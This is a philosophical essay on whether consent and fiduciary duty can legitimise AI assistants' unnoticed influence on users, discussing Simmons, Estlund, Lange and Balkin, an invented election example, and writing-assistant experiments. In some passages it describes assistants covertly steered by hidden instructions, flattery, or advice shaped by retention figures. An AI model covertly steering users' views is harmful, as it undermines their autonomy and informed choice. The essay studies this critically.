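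The user must also have intended to consent, and so to change what she and the developer owe each other. She more likely intended to get past a screen. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* describes Raz's example of a park with a notice saying that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. People who walk in past the notice normally mean to enjoy the park, not to take on an obligation. But a tenant who signs a lease while thinking only about the garden still owes the rent, because everybody knows what signing a lease does. Clicking "agree" is more like signing the lease, while merely continuing to use the service is more like walking into the park.

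The user was competent when she consented in January, as a sober and calm adult. The developer's influence reached her later, perhaps at two in the morning after an argument with her manager. Her later state doesn't necessarily cancel her consent, since a surgical patient also consents before the anaesthetic. But the patient must have known when she signed the form what the surgeon was going to do.

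Consent is voluntary only if it is free of coercion, undue influence, exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage. Nobody forced the woman to sign up, and she could have asked a friend about the job. She couldn't negotiate the terms, but railway passengers can't negotiate either, and they still agree to pay the fare. As for content, Simmons notes that most legal systems won't enforce an agreement to become a slave or to let someone kill you. Ordinary career advice is nowhere near this limit, but terms that let a developer steer her permanently and by any means might be.

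The January click is therefore weakest on knowledge. Her consent also has to be specific and hers to give, though Simmons doesn't list these requirements separately. The European Union's data protection law requires consent to be specific, and Pistilli and Trevelin add that a company using personal data for several purposes needs consent to each. The law covers data, but the reason for the rule, that a person who agrees to one thing hasn't decided about the others, applies to influence too. On whose consent counts, Locke denied that even a father could bind his children by his own promise.

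The woman clicked nothing after January, so any consent she gave during the rest of the year must have been tacit. T. R. Edward recounts an example from Simmons in which a company chairman announces that the next board meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks for objections. The members' silence counts as consent because they know he is asking for their agreement, they have a reasonable time to object, and objecting is easy. Simmons also required that objecting not have serious consequences for them. Nobody asked the woman about the September update, so her silence can't have been consent. If the developer had sent her a notice with a deadline and a button for keeping the old version, her silence might have counted as consent.

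Some philosophers think this is too strict. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats tacit consent as a reasonable but rebuttable presumption that a person actually consents. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defines it as the absence of active dissent, instead of inferring it from residence. Both ideas could help a developer argue that its users consent, since few of them protest. But silence is informative only if those who disagree would probably speak up. If the price doubled and nobody complained, that would be some evidence that users accepted it, but users can't complain about a default they have never heard of.

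### Agreeing to an unknown influence

Stone and Mittelstadt think that automated systems make informed consent difficult because people often don't know when or how someone is using such a system on them, and even those who know may be unable to understand how it produces its results. They think better disclosure could largely fix the first problem, but they are less hopeful about the second, because a complex model can have millions of interdependent features and some of the public can't or won't follow any explanation. They also argue that an informed person would need to know what data a model learned from, how its owner built it into a larger service, and what both mean for her.

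A defender of the developer can reply that consent has never required this much. Few patients know how an anaesthetic works, but their consent is valid as long as they know what it will do to them and what could go wrong. Simmons's condition likewise concerns only crucial facts. For the woman, these might be that the assistant leans towards staying put, roughly how strongly it leans, and that she can ask it to argue for leaving, which a developer could tell her in two sentences.

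That reply works only if the developer knows these things itself. An anaesthetist can draw on years of records, but a developer may never have measured how its wording affects decisions about jobs. People can consent to unknown effects, as volunteers in drug trials do, but those volunteers know they are in a trial, and researchers watch for harm and stop if they find it. A developer could tell its users that it doesn't know how its assistant affects their decisions, keep checking, and report what it found. Their consent could then be informed even though nobody knew all the effects. So opacity seems to be a stronger objection to the consent users give now than to the consent they could give under those conditions.

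### Few alternatives

A person may have no reasonable alternative to an automated system because only one provider offers what she needs, or because all the providers use such systems. Stone and Mittelstadt add that an alternative may exist but be out of practical reach, such as a school without algorithmic admissions that is too far away. Poor and marginalised people have the fewest alternatives, so if legitimacy depended on consent, they would be more likely than others to live under illegitimate systems.

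In *Algorithms and the justification of power*, MacInnes reports on a seminar in which Lazar argued that algorithms have become so essential to daily life that most people can't reasonably do without them. Lazar was talking about search, social media and online markets. Whether AI assistants are as hard to give up depends on what happens to people who try to stop using them.

Other people's choices can also remove an alternative. Claire Benn and Lazar give the example of a service that lets people withhold most of the data on their behaviour, but where one user in five shares it. A model trained on that fifth can infer much the same things about everyone else from the little data that nobody can avoid giving. Withholding data then brings almost no benefit, and the only alternative that would make a difference is to stop using the service. The same could happen with an assistant. The woman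 might switch memory off and still get a reply shaped by what the system had learned about people who write as she does.

Consent can be valid even when there is only one option. A patient with a burst appendix and one surgeon within reach has no acceptable alternative, but she can validly consent to the operation. The surgeon didn't cause her illness and is offering to cure it. This is a good reply to Stone and Mittelstadt, who require reasonable alternatives, but it covers only what the service needs. If the surgeon also demanded the right to choose her next employer, her agreement would be worth very little, because he would be exploiting her position. Even the man on Hume's ship should probably obey the captain's orders about the lifeboats, but not orders unrelated to running the ship. People who depend on an assistant can likewise validly consent to getting answers from it, including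 the unavoidable choice of what to put first. That consent doesn't cover steering that the answers don't require.

Others hope that competition would restore the choice by letting people move to a developer whose rules they prefer. According to MacInnes, Lazar objects that if the existence of better-behaved firms justified a bad firm's conduct, the good firms would in effect be subsidising it. This argument is persuasive for conduct that wrongs people, because a firm's victims gain nothing from other firms behaving well. It is less persuasive for tone or caution, where users want different things and would benefit from a variety of assistants.

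### Changes after the click

People consent at a particular moment, but developers continue to train and adjust their models. Pistilli and Trevelin call this the temporality problem, and argue that consent becomes less valid as a system moves away from what people agreed to. They focus on people whose data goes into models. In one of their examples, a voice actor lets a company use his recordings for audiobooks, and the resulting model could also produce his voice endorsing a politician. He can hardly withdraw, because the company may have to retrain the model to remove the influence of his recordings. An assistant's user can withdraw more easily, by no longer using it, but she too agreed to something that has since changed.

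However, people can sensibly agree to things that will change. Someone who subscribes to a newspaper doesn't expect to approve next year's editor, and a gym member knows that the timetable will change. The woman could likewise agree to a service that its developer will keep revising. She could have expected a slightly warmer tone in September, but not an update that let the assistant spend her money or a new arrangement under which employers paid for prominence in its career advice. The further a change takes the service from what she signed up for, the stronger the case for asking her again.

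No sharp line separates these cases, and small changes can add up. A developer could make twelve minor updates, none important enough to notify users about, and by December have an assistant that the user would have refused in January. The developer would need to compare the current version with the one she agreed to, not just with last month's.

Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, suggest a procedure for public systems that developers could also use. For instance, before a tax authority changed the rules in an automated compliance system, it would give citizens time to review and challenge the new rules and let them opt in to major changes. This would recreate the conditions in Simmons's boardroom example, where the chairman announces a change and waits for objections.

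### Preferences that the assistant helped to form

If the woman says at the end of the year that she likes the assistant's caution, that may be because twelve months of cautious advice have made her care more about security. Her approval would then be partly a result of the influence it is supposed to justify. Hume described a similar change in the subjects of a usurper, who obey him at first out of fear and in time come to see his family as their lawful rulers. They then consent willingly, but only because his long possession of power has persuaded them that he is entitled to it whether or not they consent.

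Stone and Mittelstadt call a modern version of this effect "embeddedness". As an institution becomes part of daily life, people grow more reluctant to reconsider whether it is legitimate and more likely to overlook its misconduct. This is a problem for anyone who measures legitimacy by acceptance, as *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) does, following the political theorist David Beetham. The paper warns that a system's usefulness does not prove it is legitimate even in this sense. But a developer whose product made people less critical could still gain perceived legitimacy without treating them any better.

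All preferences have causes, though. Parents, teachers and first jobs shape what people want, and nobody concludes that adults can't consent to anything. A man who takes up the violin at thirty expects his taste in music to change. If the lessons lead him to love Bartók, that love isn't suspect, because he chose them knowing roughly what they would do. This suggests giving weight to what the woman wanted in January, and to whether she knew then that a year of advice might change her attitude to risk.

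Benn and Lazar suggest another test in their discussion of advertising, where they argue that influence can be wrong when it depends on hiding a fact whose disclosure would make it less effective. Suppose someone told the woman in December about the principle that favours caution and showed her how it had affected the replies she received. Still liking the advice would be a reason to take her approval seriously, and feeling tricked would be a reason not to. The test could fail for a person whom the influence had changed so thoroughly that nothing would bother her. It is still more practical than looking for the preferences she would have had without any influence, which don't exist. Someone who has used assistants since childhood has no earlier period without their influence to compare with, so disclosure may be the only test available for him.

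### An invented election

The woman can agree to risks to herself, but her use of an assistant may also affect people who never agreed to anything. Imagine a country with 100 million voters, 40 million of whom use the same assistant. These figures, and the rest of the example, are invented. The assistant answers questions about two candidates, and its choice of what to mention first moves a net 1 in 100 of its users from candidate A to candidate B:

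40,000,000 × 0.01 = 400,000 voters

Each of the 400,000 people who switch takes one vote from A and gives one to B, so the margin changes by 800,000 votes. If A would have won by 50.2 million to 49.8 million, B now wins by the same margin. A would still have won with an original lead of more than 800,000. If the assistant had led 400,000 of A's supporters to stay at home instead of switching, the candidates would have tied. Only experiments can show whether one in 100 is a realistic figure.

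It is hard to say whose consent could cover B's victory. The 400,000 who switched may have agreed to the assistant's influence on their own opinions, but they couldn't agree on behalf of the country. The other 39.6 million users agreed, at most, to be open to influence themselves, not to live under a president who won because of its effect on others. The 60 million who don't use the assistant didn't agree even to that. In the seminar that MacInnes describes, Lazar made the same point about social media, saying that people who stay off Twitter still have to live with any polarisation it causes. A vote among all 100 million wouldn't obviously help either, because Simmons holds that a majority's authority over a person seems to depend on her own earlier consent to its rule.

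Benn and Lazar use the term "stochastic manipulation" for influence through targeted advertising, recommendations and search that is slight for each person but large across a population. They add that little is at stake for any one user in an election, because her vote almost certainly won't decide it.

Benn and Lazar also argue that a manipulator wrongs a person less seriously when the attempt was unlikely to succeed. They reason that an unlikely attempt that succeeds isn't much worse than one that fails. If it were also as serious as an attempt that was certain to succeed, the 99 users whom the assistant didn't sway would have nearly as strong a complaint as someone whom a manipulator was certain to sway. They find that implausible. They conclude that the individual complaints are fairly weak, and that the serious objection is to a few people having so much power over a population. They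 think such influence also damages democratic debate, even if it doesn't work, because citizens who believe that others are under somebody's control stop trusting what those people say.

Their word "manipulation" doesn't quite fit here, because residual influence excludes deliberate manipulation and the developer in the example may not have been trying to help B. But the margin changes by the same amount whatever the developer intended.

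The comparison with newspapers applies here too, since columnists often affect elections without the losers' consent. A defender could add that voters have no right to have their fellow citizens left uninfluenced, so the 60 million have no claim that needs waiving. This is right about the outcome, since nobody is entitled to a victory for A. But the 60 million could still object that one company has far more influence over the result than any citizen and answers to none of them. A columnist has rivals in the same paper, and readers usually know her politics. If the assistant's influence is like a columnist's, the developer can answer the other voters without appealing to its users' consent, and if it is more like a private power over elections, that consent isn't enough.

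### Renewed and imagined consent

A developer could solve most of the problem of later updates by asking for consent again every year and before any major change, and by making consent easy to withdraw, provided that users didn't come to treat each request as a formality. Withdrawal wouldn't undo decisions that a person had already made on the assistant's advice. Renewal also makes the problem of altered preferences slightly worse, because by each renewal the assistant has been influencing the user for longer. Each request would therefore need to tell users how the assistant had been steering them as well as what was about to change.

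A developer might also claim that users would have agreed if it had asked them. Simmons distinguishes three kinds of hypothetical consent. Ideal consent is what fully rational people would agree to. Counterfactual consent is what real people could or would have agreed to if someone had pressed them for an answer. Dispositional consent is what they would have agreed to if they had been able, as when doctors treat an unconscious accident victim. Simmons thinks that only dispositional consent justifies an arrangement by consent, and that people who appeal to the other two are trying to show that the arrangement is good or acceptable whatever anyone agreed to. A developer that says any rational user would accept its cautious default is in effect saying that the default is good for users. That may be true, but it is the argument from benefit again. Dispositional consent doesn't apply to the woman's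 case either, because she was conscious and the developer could have asked her.

Philosophers in the social contract tradition disagree about which forms of consent count at all. Chung and Schiff compare five of them.

| Philosopher | Explicit consent | Tacit consent | Hypothetical consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Subjects authorise a sovereign once, permanently | Continued obedience, often from necessity | Rational people would submit out of fear of insecurity |
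| Locke | People join a political society voluntarily | Use of public goods, with a right to leave | Small role: reasonable people would accept a government that protects rights |
| Rousseau | Citizens vote on the laws | Not sufficient | Citizens would take part as equals in forming the general will |
| Rawls | An imagined agreement takes its place | Marginal | Central: what people would choose without knowing their own position in society |
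| Nozick | People associate voluntarily | People don't resist an association that protects them | No role |

Locke would give some weight to a year of use without complaint, but Rousseau would give it none because he wanted citizens to take an active part in making the rules. Rawls would ask whether people would choose the rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own circumstances, such as whether they had savings. Nozick would reply that an imagined agreement gives nobody permission to do anything.

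Chung and Schiff conclude that using a digital service isn't a sufficient moral basis for binding authority, especially if people have little choice. They have in mind AI in public administration, such as automated welfare and tax systems. Someone who refuses to deal with a welfare system may lose her income, which is much more than she would lose by refusing career advice from a chatbot. Their conclusion is therefore more convincing for government services that run on a developer's model than for a voluntary chat app.

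### When refusing would be wrong

In *Normative Consent and Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund rejects the view that nobody has authority over a person without her actual consent. His *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* starts from the observation that people can have moral obligations they never agreed to. Somebody who passes a stranger in need, for example, may have to help. Philosophers already accept that consent is sometimes null, for instance when a person gives it under coercion. Estlund extends this to refusals. If refusing an authority would be wrong, a person's refusal is null, and she is under the authority as if she had consented. He calls this normative consent.

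His best-known example is a flight attendant who, after a crash, tells an able-bodied passenger to do as she says so that they can help the injured. The passenger has a duty to obey her even if he declines.

Normative consent could justify some of what developers do. When an assistant withholds instructions for making a bomb, a user who refuses to accept the restriction is probably acting wrongly, so on Estlund's view his objection has no force and the developer doesn't need his actual consent. But it isn't wrong for the woman to decline a company's influence over her career. She may prefer to hear from her sister, or from nobody. Normative consent therefore covers an assistant's refusals that protect other people from serious harm, but not the choices of tone, emphasis and caution that make up most residual influence.

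It also has to explain why a particular party should be in charge. The flight attendant is trained and on the spot, and is the obvious person to coordinate the rescue. A developer can say that it alone controls its model, but a public regulator could give the developer instructions, and people might have a better reason to accept the regulator's authority than the developer's.

### Agreement to a procedure

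Players who agree to the rules of a match have usually agreed to accept the result, even if they lose. IAPSS's *Tacit consent individual will and political obligation* accepts that players tacitly consent to the rules of a game, because there is a clear moment when they decide to take part, but says that citizens of a state never have such a moment. Users of an assistant do have one, when they sign up. Locke similarly thought that people who join a political society thereby agree to accept what the majority decides.

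A developer could build on this by having users agree to a way of making decisions. For example, an assembly of users chosen by lot might decide how cautious the assistant should be about resignations, publish its reasons and hear appeals. If the woman knew about the assembly and agreed to accept its decisions, she would have little complaint even if she disliked the result. She wouldn't need to understand the model or approve each update, so this repair deals with opacity and change better than the others do.

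It works only if the developer can't overrule the assembly or abolish it when its decisions become inconvenient. Terms of service that let a company change anything at any time are technically an agreement to a procedure too, but one in which the company decides. Simmons's condition about acceptable content applies here, since the more open-ended such a clause is, the closer it comes to submission.

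Even a good assembly of users could represent only users. The 60 million other voters in the hypothetical election would have no seats in it. Including them would make it a public institution, and democratic authorisation is the better argument for an institution of that kind.

### What a user can waive

Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimise systems with low stakes, because people can reasonably go without something that doesn't matter much. Assistants are hard to classify this way. The woman uses the same account for recipes and for advice on whether to resign, and one click in January covers both. A developer following this view could treat the click as enough for recipes, and ask her to choose how cautious the assistant should be when she raises a decision about her livelihood. The invented election is a harder case because each user's stake is tiny but the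 total effect is not, so a rule based only on the stakes for each individual would allow it.

If the woman is properly informed and has an alternative, she can waive a good deal. She can accept a tone she finds cold, refusals that affect only her, the storage of facts about her own life, and advice that leans towards caution. If she stays in the job on that advice and regrets it, she has no grounds for complaint about a risk she knowingly took. Adults accept larger risks when they borrow money or climb mountains.

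But she can't waive a complaint that belongs to someone else. In March she told the assistant that her manager was incompetent, and her consent to memory doesn't settle whether a company may keep that description of him. She also can't accept the assistant's effect on an election on behalf of voters who don't use it. She may also be unable to waive some complaints of her own, such as a complaint against unlimited steering, because what that agreement permits would make it invalid.

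It is harder to say whether she can waive her complaint as a citizen. She can certainly stop objecting, on her own account, to one company having the power to tip an election. But if the wrong lies in the unequal relation between the company and all the voters, her waiver doesn't change that relation, because the company would still have the same power over her and her neighbours.

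## Fiduciary theory: what developers owe users whatever the terms say

A surgeon may not choose an implant because its manufacturer pays him, even if nothing in the patient's consent form rules it out. The surgeon is a fiduciary. He has discretion over the patient's interests and she relies on him, so he must use that discretion for her benefit. If AI developers are also fiduciaries, they owe users duties that aren't in the terms of service, and they owe them even if clicking "I agree" wasn't valid consent.

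A trustee is the standard example of a fiduciary. If a grandmother leaves money for a boy's education and names a trustee to manage it, she can't specify which shares to buy in ten years' time. The trustee has to use his judgement, and the boy can't supervise him. The legal scholar Jack Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, explains that a fiduciary must manage the assets with care, must never use them against the beneficiary, and usually has to avoid conflicts of interest. A contract alone can't protect the beneficiary, because nobody can list in advance every decision the fiduciary will face. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, likewise describe the duty as adding loyalty and care to whatever the contract specifies.

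### From control to obligation

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), the philosopher Benjamin Lange argues that the developers of AI assistants are already in this position towards many users. He starts with developers' continuing control over how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes, which affects users' time, attention, mental health and ability to make decisions.

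Users are also vulnerable to the developer's choices. The woman who asked about her job can't inspect the training data or the tests. She can change a setting, hold back a detail or leave, but none of this protects her from a choice the developer made for reasons unrelated to her welfare. By June the assistant has stored her complaints about her manager and adapted to her habits, so she depends more on the developer's good judgement than she did in January.

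Lange thinks control creates a fiduciary relationship only when it comes with an undertaking, in which one party commits itself, in words or through its conduct, to serving the other, who has good reason to count on that commitment. Control alone isn't enough, since employers have discretion over much of their employees' welfare without being their fiduciaries. He thinks developers give this undertaking by designing an assistant that seems attentive, constant and concerned for the user, which invites her to treat its advice as being for her sake. He adds that fiduciary law typically holds people to such undertakings even when a contract disclaims them.

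Lange treats fiduciary status as a yes-or-no question that depends on what the developer built the assistant for, how much disclosure and personalisation it invites, and how long people are meant to keep using it. A companion app would qualify, as would a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months with her own custom instructions, but a single request for a recipe wouldn't. When the relationship is fiduciary, all four duties apply, though they are more demanding for a companion app than for a productivity tool. If a second firm runs the product, each duty falls on whoever has the relevant control.

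Developers will probably deny that they have given such an undertaking. A hotel receptionist can be attentive too, but doesn't become a guest's fiduciary by listening to her talk about her divorce. Lange can answer that the receptionist doesn't then advise the guest for months based on what she has disclosed. This answer is convincing when a user seeks career advice, but less so when he has spent a year asking for spreadsheet formulas. It also seems to imply that a developer could reduce its duties by making its assistant colder and more forgetful, which is defensible because people would then rely on the assistant less.

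### Loyalty, care, candour and good faith

Loyalty requires the developer to use its control in users' interests and not to put its own interests, or an advertiser's, above theirs. Signals that track whether users benefited create no conflict of interest, but retention and revenue figures do. Lange wants companies to separate the teams responsible for engagement figures from those that design how the assistant treats users. Satisfaction ratings measure benefit imperfectly, so relying on them is at first only a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows that the ratings reward flattery and does nothing because a correction would reduce engagement.

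Care requires competent judgement, which includes finding out what one needs to know. Lange wants developers to monitor patterns across their users because some harms build up over months and don't show in any single reply. If the cautious default kept thousands of people in jobs they later wished they had left, no user could discover the pattern alone, but the developer might. In his view, a developer that could have looked and didn't is in breach even if it couldn't have prevented the harm. A company that says monitoring costs too much should let outsiders with no commercial tie to it check its figures and publish what they find.

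Candour requires the developer to tell users the facts they need to protect themselves. The developer should have notified the woman before the September update, with reasons and enough time to decide whether to stay. A warning in January wouldn't be enough for a persistent tendency such as flattery, because people forget it or assume the current reply is an exception. Lange concludes that the assistant must also be candid during the conversation.

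Good faith concerns the developer's grounds for changing an assistant. Lange imagines a company that decides its users would be better off if the assistant resisted them more. It expects engagement to fall, announces the change with its reasons, and goes ahead. The company has been loyal, careful and candid, but he still finds a breach, because users didn't accept the company's idea of what is good for them by signing up for an assistant. He compares the company to a trustee who invests competently but follows her own ideology. Such changes would need a stronger justification and, where possible, a setting that lets users choose. Changes are different if their real purpose is to comply with the law, prevent abuse or protect children.

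Whether the woman has a complaint under good faith then depends largely on when the company adopted the principle favouring caution. If it was already there in January, she has none, because Lange leaves developers wide latitude over the design that people sign up to. If the company added it in September for her own good, she has one. Either way, she may have a complaint about candour, since nobody told her about it.

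Good faith can also conflict with care. A company that learns its assistant is flattering people into bad decisions should correct this, but some users will like the flattery and call the correction paternalism. Lange suggests that independent reviewers could judge whether these users are failing to notice a harm or prefer what they have. That would be better than leaving the judgment to a company with a commercial stake, but users still wouldn't get to decide.

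### Breach without harm

A trustee who invests the boy's money in a venture she personally profits from breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds. Her wrong is in how she made the decision, because he can't rely on her judgement while she has a stake in the outcome.

Suppose a developer discovered that people in dull jobs chat with its assistant more than people in new jobs, and let retention figures shape the assistant's answers about resigning. Staying might still be the right advice for the woman. On Lange's account she would have a complaint anyway, and she wouldn't need to prove that the advice left her worse off. She probably couldn't prove it, because nobody knows how the other job would have gone. Lange's account therefore has a large practical advantage over theories that make legitimacy depend on whether users benefit.

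Under fiduciary law, a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if possible, otherwise neutralise it so that it doesn't affect their judgement, and if that fails, stop the conflicted activity. Separating teams and keeping audit trails can only neutralise the conflict, since the company still wants engagement. Lange doubts that this is enough at present. A financial adviser's commission is distinct from her advice, but a commercial assistant's engagement figure is closely tied to the target that engineers optimise, and the two are hard to separate with current methods.

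It is unclear how much developers would have to stop doing. Lange says loyalty permits profit and forbids only subordinating users' interests to it, but he also says a conflict of interest is itself a breach. Every company with subscribers wants to keep them, so on the stricter reading, merely selling a $20 subscription would put a developer in breach. More plausibly, the breach begins when the wish to keep subscribers shapes what the assistant tells them. Outsiders can seldom check whether that has happened, which is why the audit trails matter.

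### Information fiduciaries and their critics

Lange's argument derives from Balkin's proposal about personal data. Balkin pointed out that an online service normally owes its users only what its terms promise, and it can often rewrite the terms. If the law made the service an "information fiduciary", it couldn't use people's sensitive data against them even if it had promised nothing. He also expected this approach to be easier to defend constitutionally, because American free-speech law allows limits on what doctors and lawyers disclose about their clients that it might not allow on what strangers disclose. The duties would vary with the kind of service and how dependent it makes its users, and a company wouldn't have them just because it was large.

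Balkin and Zittrain (2016), in *A Grand Bargain to Protect Digital Privacy*, suggested that the federal government offer companies incentives to accept the role of fiduciary. In late 2018 more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill based on the idea, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sounded sympathetic. The legal scholar David Pozen (2019), in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, called the proposal "flawed—likely beyond repair".

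Pozen and Lina Khan set out their objections in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) and summarised them for a symposium on the essay. They argue that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, who often gain from what is bad for users. Doctors need sensitive information to treat people, whereas Facebook collects it to make money from advertisers. Patients understand the core terms of their treatment, but surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know that it collected data to classify their interests and traits.

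Khan and Pozen thought market dominance mattered more than any of this. In a passage quoted in the Open Markets Institute's *“Information Fiduciaries” Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies*, they said reformers should ask whether a firm like Google "ought to enjoy that kind of power in the first place". They feared that the fiduciary label would make the public complacent and displace stronger measures such as breaking up companies.

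Balkin (2020), in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, answered that the model was fully consistent with managers' duties to shareholders but would still transform how companies make money. He agreed that it couldn't replace competition law. Platforms in the United States have broad immunity for what their users post, and he proposed granting it only to platforms that accept fiduciary duties, let other applications connect to their services, and open their algorithms to regulators.

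Andrew Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) gives a fuller reply to the objection that duties to users would conflict with directors' duties to shareholders. Delaware, where these companies incorporate, requires directors to pursue profit within the law. If a statute required a company to serve its users' interests, directors would have to comply even when breaking it would benefit shareholders. The asset manager BlackRock already owes fiduciary duties to its customers while its directors owe duties to shareholders.

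Tuch's reply answers the shareholder objection only once a legislature has imposed the duty. Lange writes about how companies should organise themselves, not about legal remedies. Without a legal duty, a board that followed his advice would be using its own discretion, and the next board could stop following it.

Some of the other objections are weaker against assistants than against Facebook. The woman can't get useful advice about resigning without describing her savings and her contract, the assistant gives her an individual answer, and she may be paying for it. She is therefore more like a lawyer's client than a Facebook user was. Lange also claims less than Balkin, since he covers only extended use of assistants and proposes fiduciary duties as a complement to regulation and competition policy. The objection about dominance, however, is no weaker. Pozen told Andy Fitch in an interview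 that fiduciary duties and structural reform could go together in theory, but he doubted they would in political practice, because much of the fiduciary idea's appeal was that it called for only light regulation.

### Duties as default terms

Another theory of fiduciary duty would give consent an even larger role. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (1993) that fiduciary duties are only default contract terms, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. These defaults are the terms the parties would have chosen if they had bargained over the matter. On this view, a developer could state in its terms that it adjusts replies to keep people subscribed, and a user who accepted this would have no grounds to complain of disloyalty.

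Lange mentions this contractarian view without settling the dispute. He needs only the claim that developers owe users more than the terms they agreed to, and a default term supports that claim as long as the contract is silent. The dispute matters when a company writes the duty out of the contract. Even then, if the woman clicked to accept the terms without learning about the cautious principle, she would have learned little about a waiver of loyalty on page 14. Her click is therefore weak evidence that she bargained the duty away, even if the duties rest on what the parties would have bargained for.

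The traditional view also allows exceptions by consent, since a lawyer may disclose a secret if the client agrees. The two theories may therefore agree when a user hears about a particular conflict and accepts it. They differ over a general clause that gives up loyalty altogether. A contractarian could enforce the clause if the user really agreed to it. Lange could object that the assistant still invites her in every conversation to rely on the loyalty that the clause disclaims.

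### A trustee nobody appointed

The boy's trustee has his position because the grandmother owned the money and was entitled to choose who would manage it. Lange says developers hold their control in trust, but nobody with a comparable right to give it gave it to them. Users may have done so when they signed up, but that is the argument from consent again, with the same weaknesses. Fiduciary duties govern how a developer must use its power and for whose benefit, but they don't settle who should hold it. If the careful investor took over her friend's money, she would owe him scrupulous management, but she still wouldn't have had the right to take it.

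Good faith comes closest to answering the "who" question, because it makes some changes depend on what users authorised. Lange also wants users to take part in decisions about major revisions where feasible. But if the company can dissolve the review board or ignore the users, a republican would say it still dominates them. The duties would protect users better against domination if a court or regulator could enforce them.

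Fiduciary duties allow a user to ask whose interests shaped the advice, as well as to complain about it as any dissatisfied customer can. But the word "fiduciary" could make a company's power look rightful before anything has changed. Lange warns that developers might adopt his measures, claim to comply and leave the underlying conflict intact.

### Outsiders, rival users and the duty to watch

Fiduciaries owe their duties to particular people. In the invented election, the assistant's developer owes no loyalty to the 60 million voters who don't use the assistant, because they aren't its beneficiaries. Balkin's 2020 version extends the duties to anyone whose data a company collects, so it would protect the manager whom the woman called incompetent, but not the voters. Loyalty to users can even make outsiders worse off, since a perfectly loyal assistant would help a landlord gain an advantage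 over his tenants.

Users' interests can also conflict. For example, two users may ask for help applying for the same job. Lange leaves such cases for later work. He also leaves open what developers owe people who didn't choose the assistant, such as employees whose firm installed it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another gap. If a user runs one on her own computer and adjusts it, the developer no longer has the continuing control that the argument starts from.

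Under the duty of care, a developer has to observe users more closely to detect harms that build up over months, and Lange acknowledges that this is itself a form of power over them. A company could instead design its system so that it can't read conversations. Lange accepts this if the purpose is privacy, but calls it evasion if the purpose is to avoid learning about harm. He would have companies document their reasons so that reviewers can tell the difference. The woman might reasonably prefer that nobody analyse what she types about her manager, even if it means that nobody notices how a year of cautious advice is affecting her.

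## Experiments on how assistants change users' views, and whether users notice

If the woman who asked about her job stays in it, nobody can tell from her conversations whether the assistant's caution led her to stay or she would have stayed anyway. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to assistants with different leanings, or to no assistant, and comparing the groups' opinions. Some of these experiments use a leaning that participants neither asked for nor knew about, which is the closest researchers can come to producing residual influence on demand. Others instruct a model to argue for a position, which resembles a political campaign more than an ordinary request for help.

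### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had a writing assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested the next few words in grey whenever they paused. They could accept the words one at a time or keep typing. Hidden instructions made the suggestions positive about social media for one group and negative for the other. The whole task took about six minutes.

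People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Convenience explains some of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished quickly. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and those who spent four to six minutes on the post still leaned towards the view the assistant's suggestions supported.

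The leaning also showed up in a survey after the writing task. Of the unaided group, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had favoured it. Researchers often report such differences as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Here *d* was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. These are small effects by the usual convention, though ten percentage points is a large difference for a six-minute task. Having an assistant can't by itself explain the shift, because the two assistants moved people in opposite directions.

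Few participants noticed the assistant's bias or influence. Of those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. About 20% of those who disagreed believed that it had influenced their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their opinions beforehand, because people might have felt committed to their first answer. They asked at the end what participants had thought before the task, and the assistants had affected those recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation. If a few minutes with an assistant can change what people remember thinking, the woman's memory in December of what she wanted in January may not be reliable. To judge her consent by what she wanted in January, somebody would need to have asked her then.

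The researchers deliberately gave the assistant a strong leaning, and 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported its assigned side. To achieve this, they had to repeat the hidden instruction throughout the text, because GPT-3's suggestions otherwise supported whatever a writer was strongly arguing. An ordinary assistant may therefore reinforce people's existing views more often than it replaces them.

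### Arguments on a list and arguments in the text

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University led a larger follow-up with several of the same researchers, published in 2026. It included two experiments with a total of 2,582 participants (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided, another received suggestions from an assistant that favoured testing, and a third read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing. On a five-point scale, the group with suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than the unaided group. They also moved further than the group that read the list. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

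The list matters because people have little reason to complain about being persuaded by a good argument. Reading the arguments changed people's views less than writing with them as suggestions did, so something about the writing evidently added to the arguments' effect. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or found the suggested points easier to recall. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

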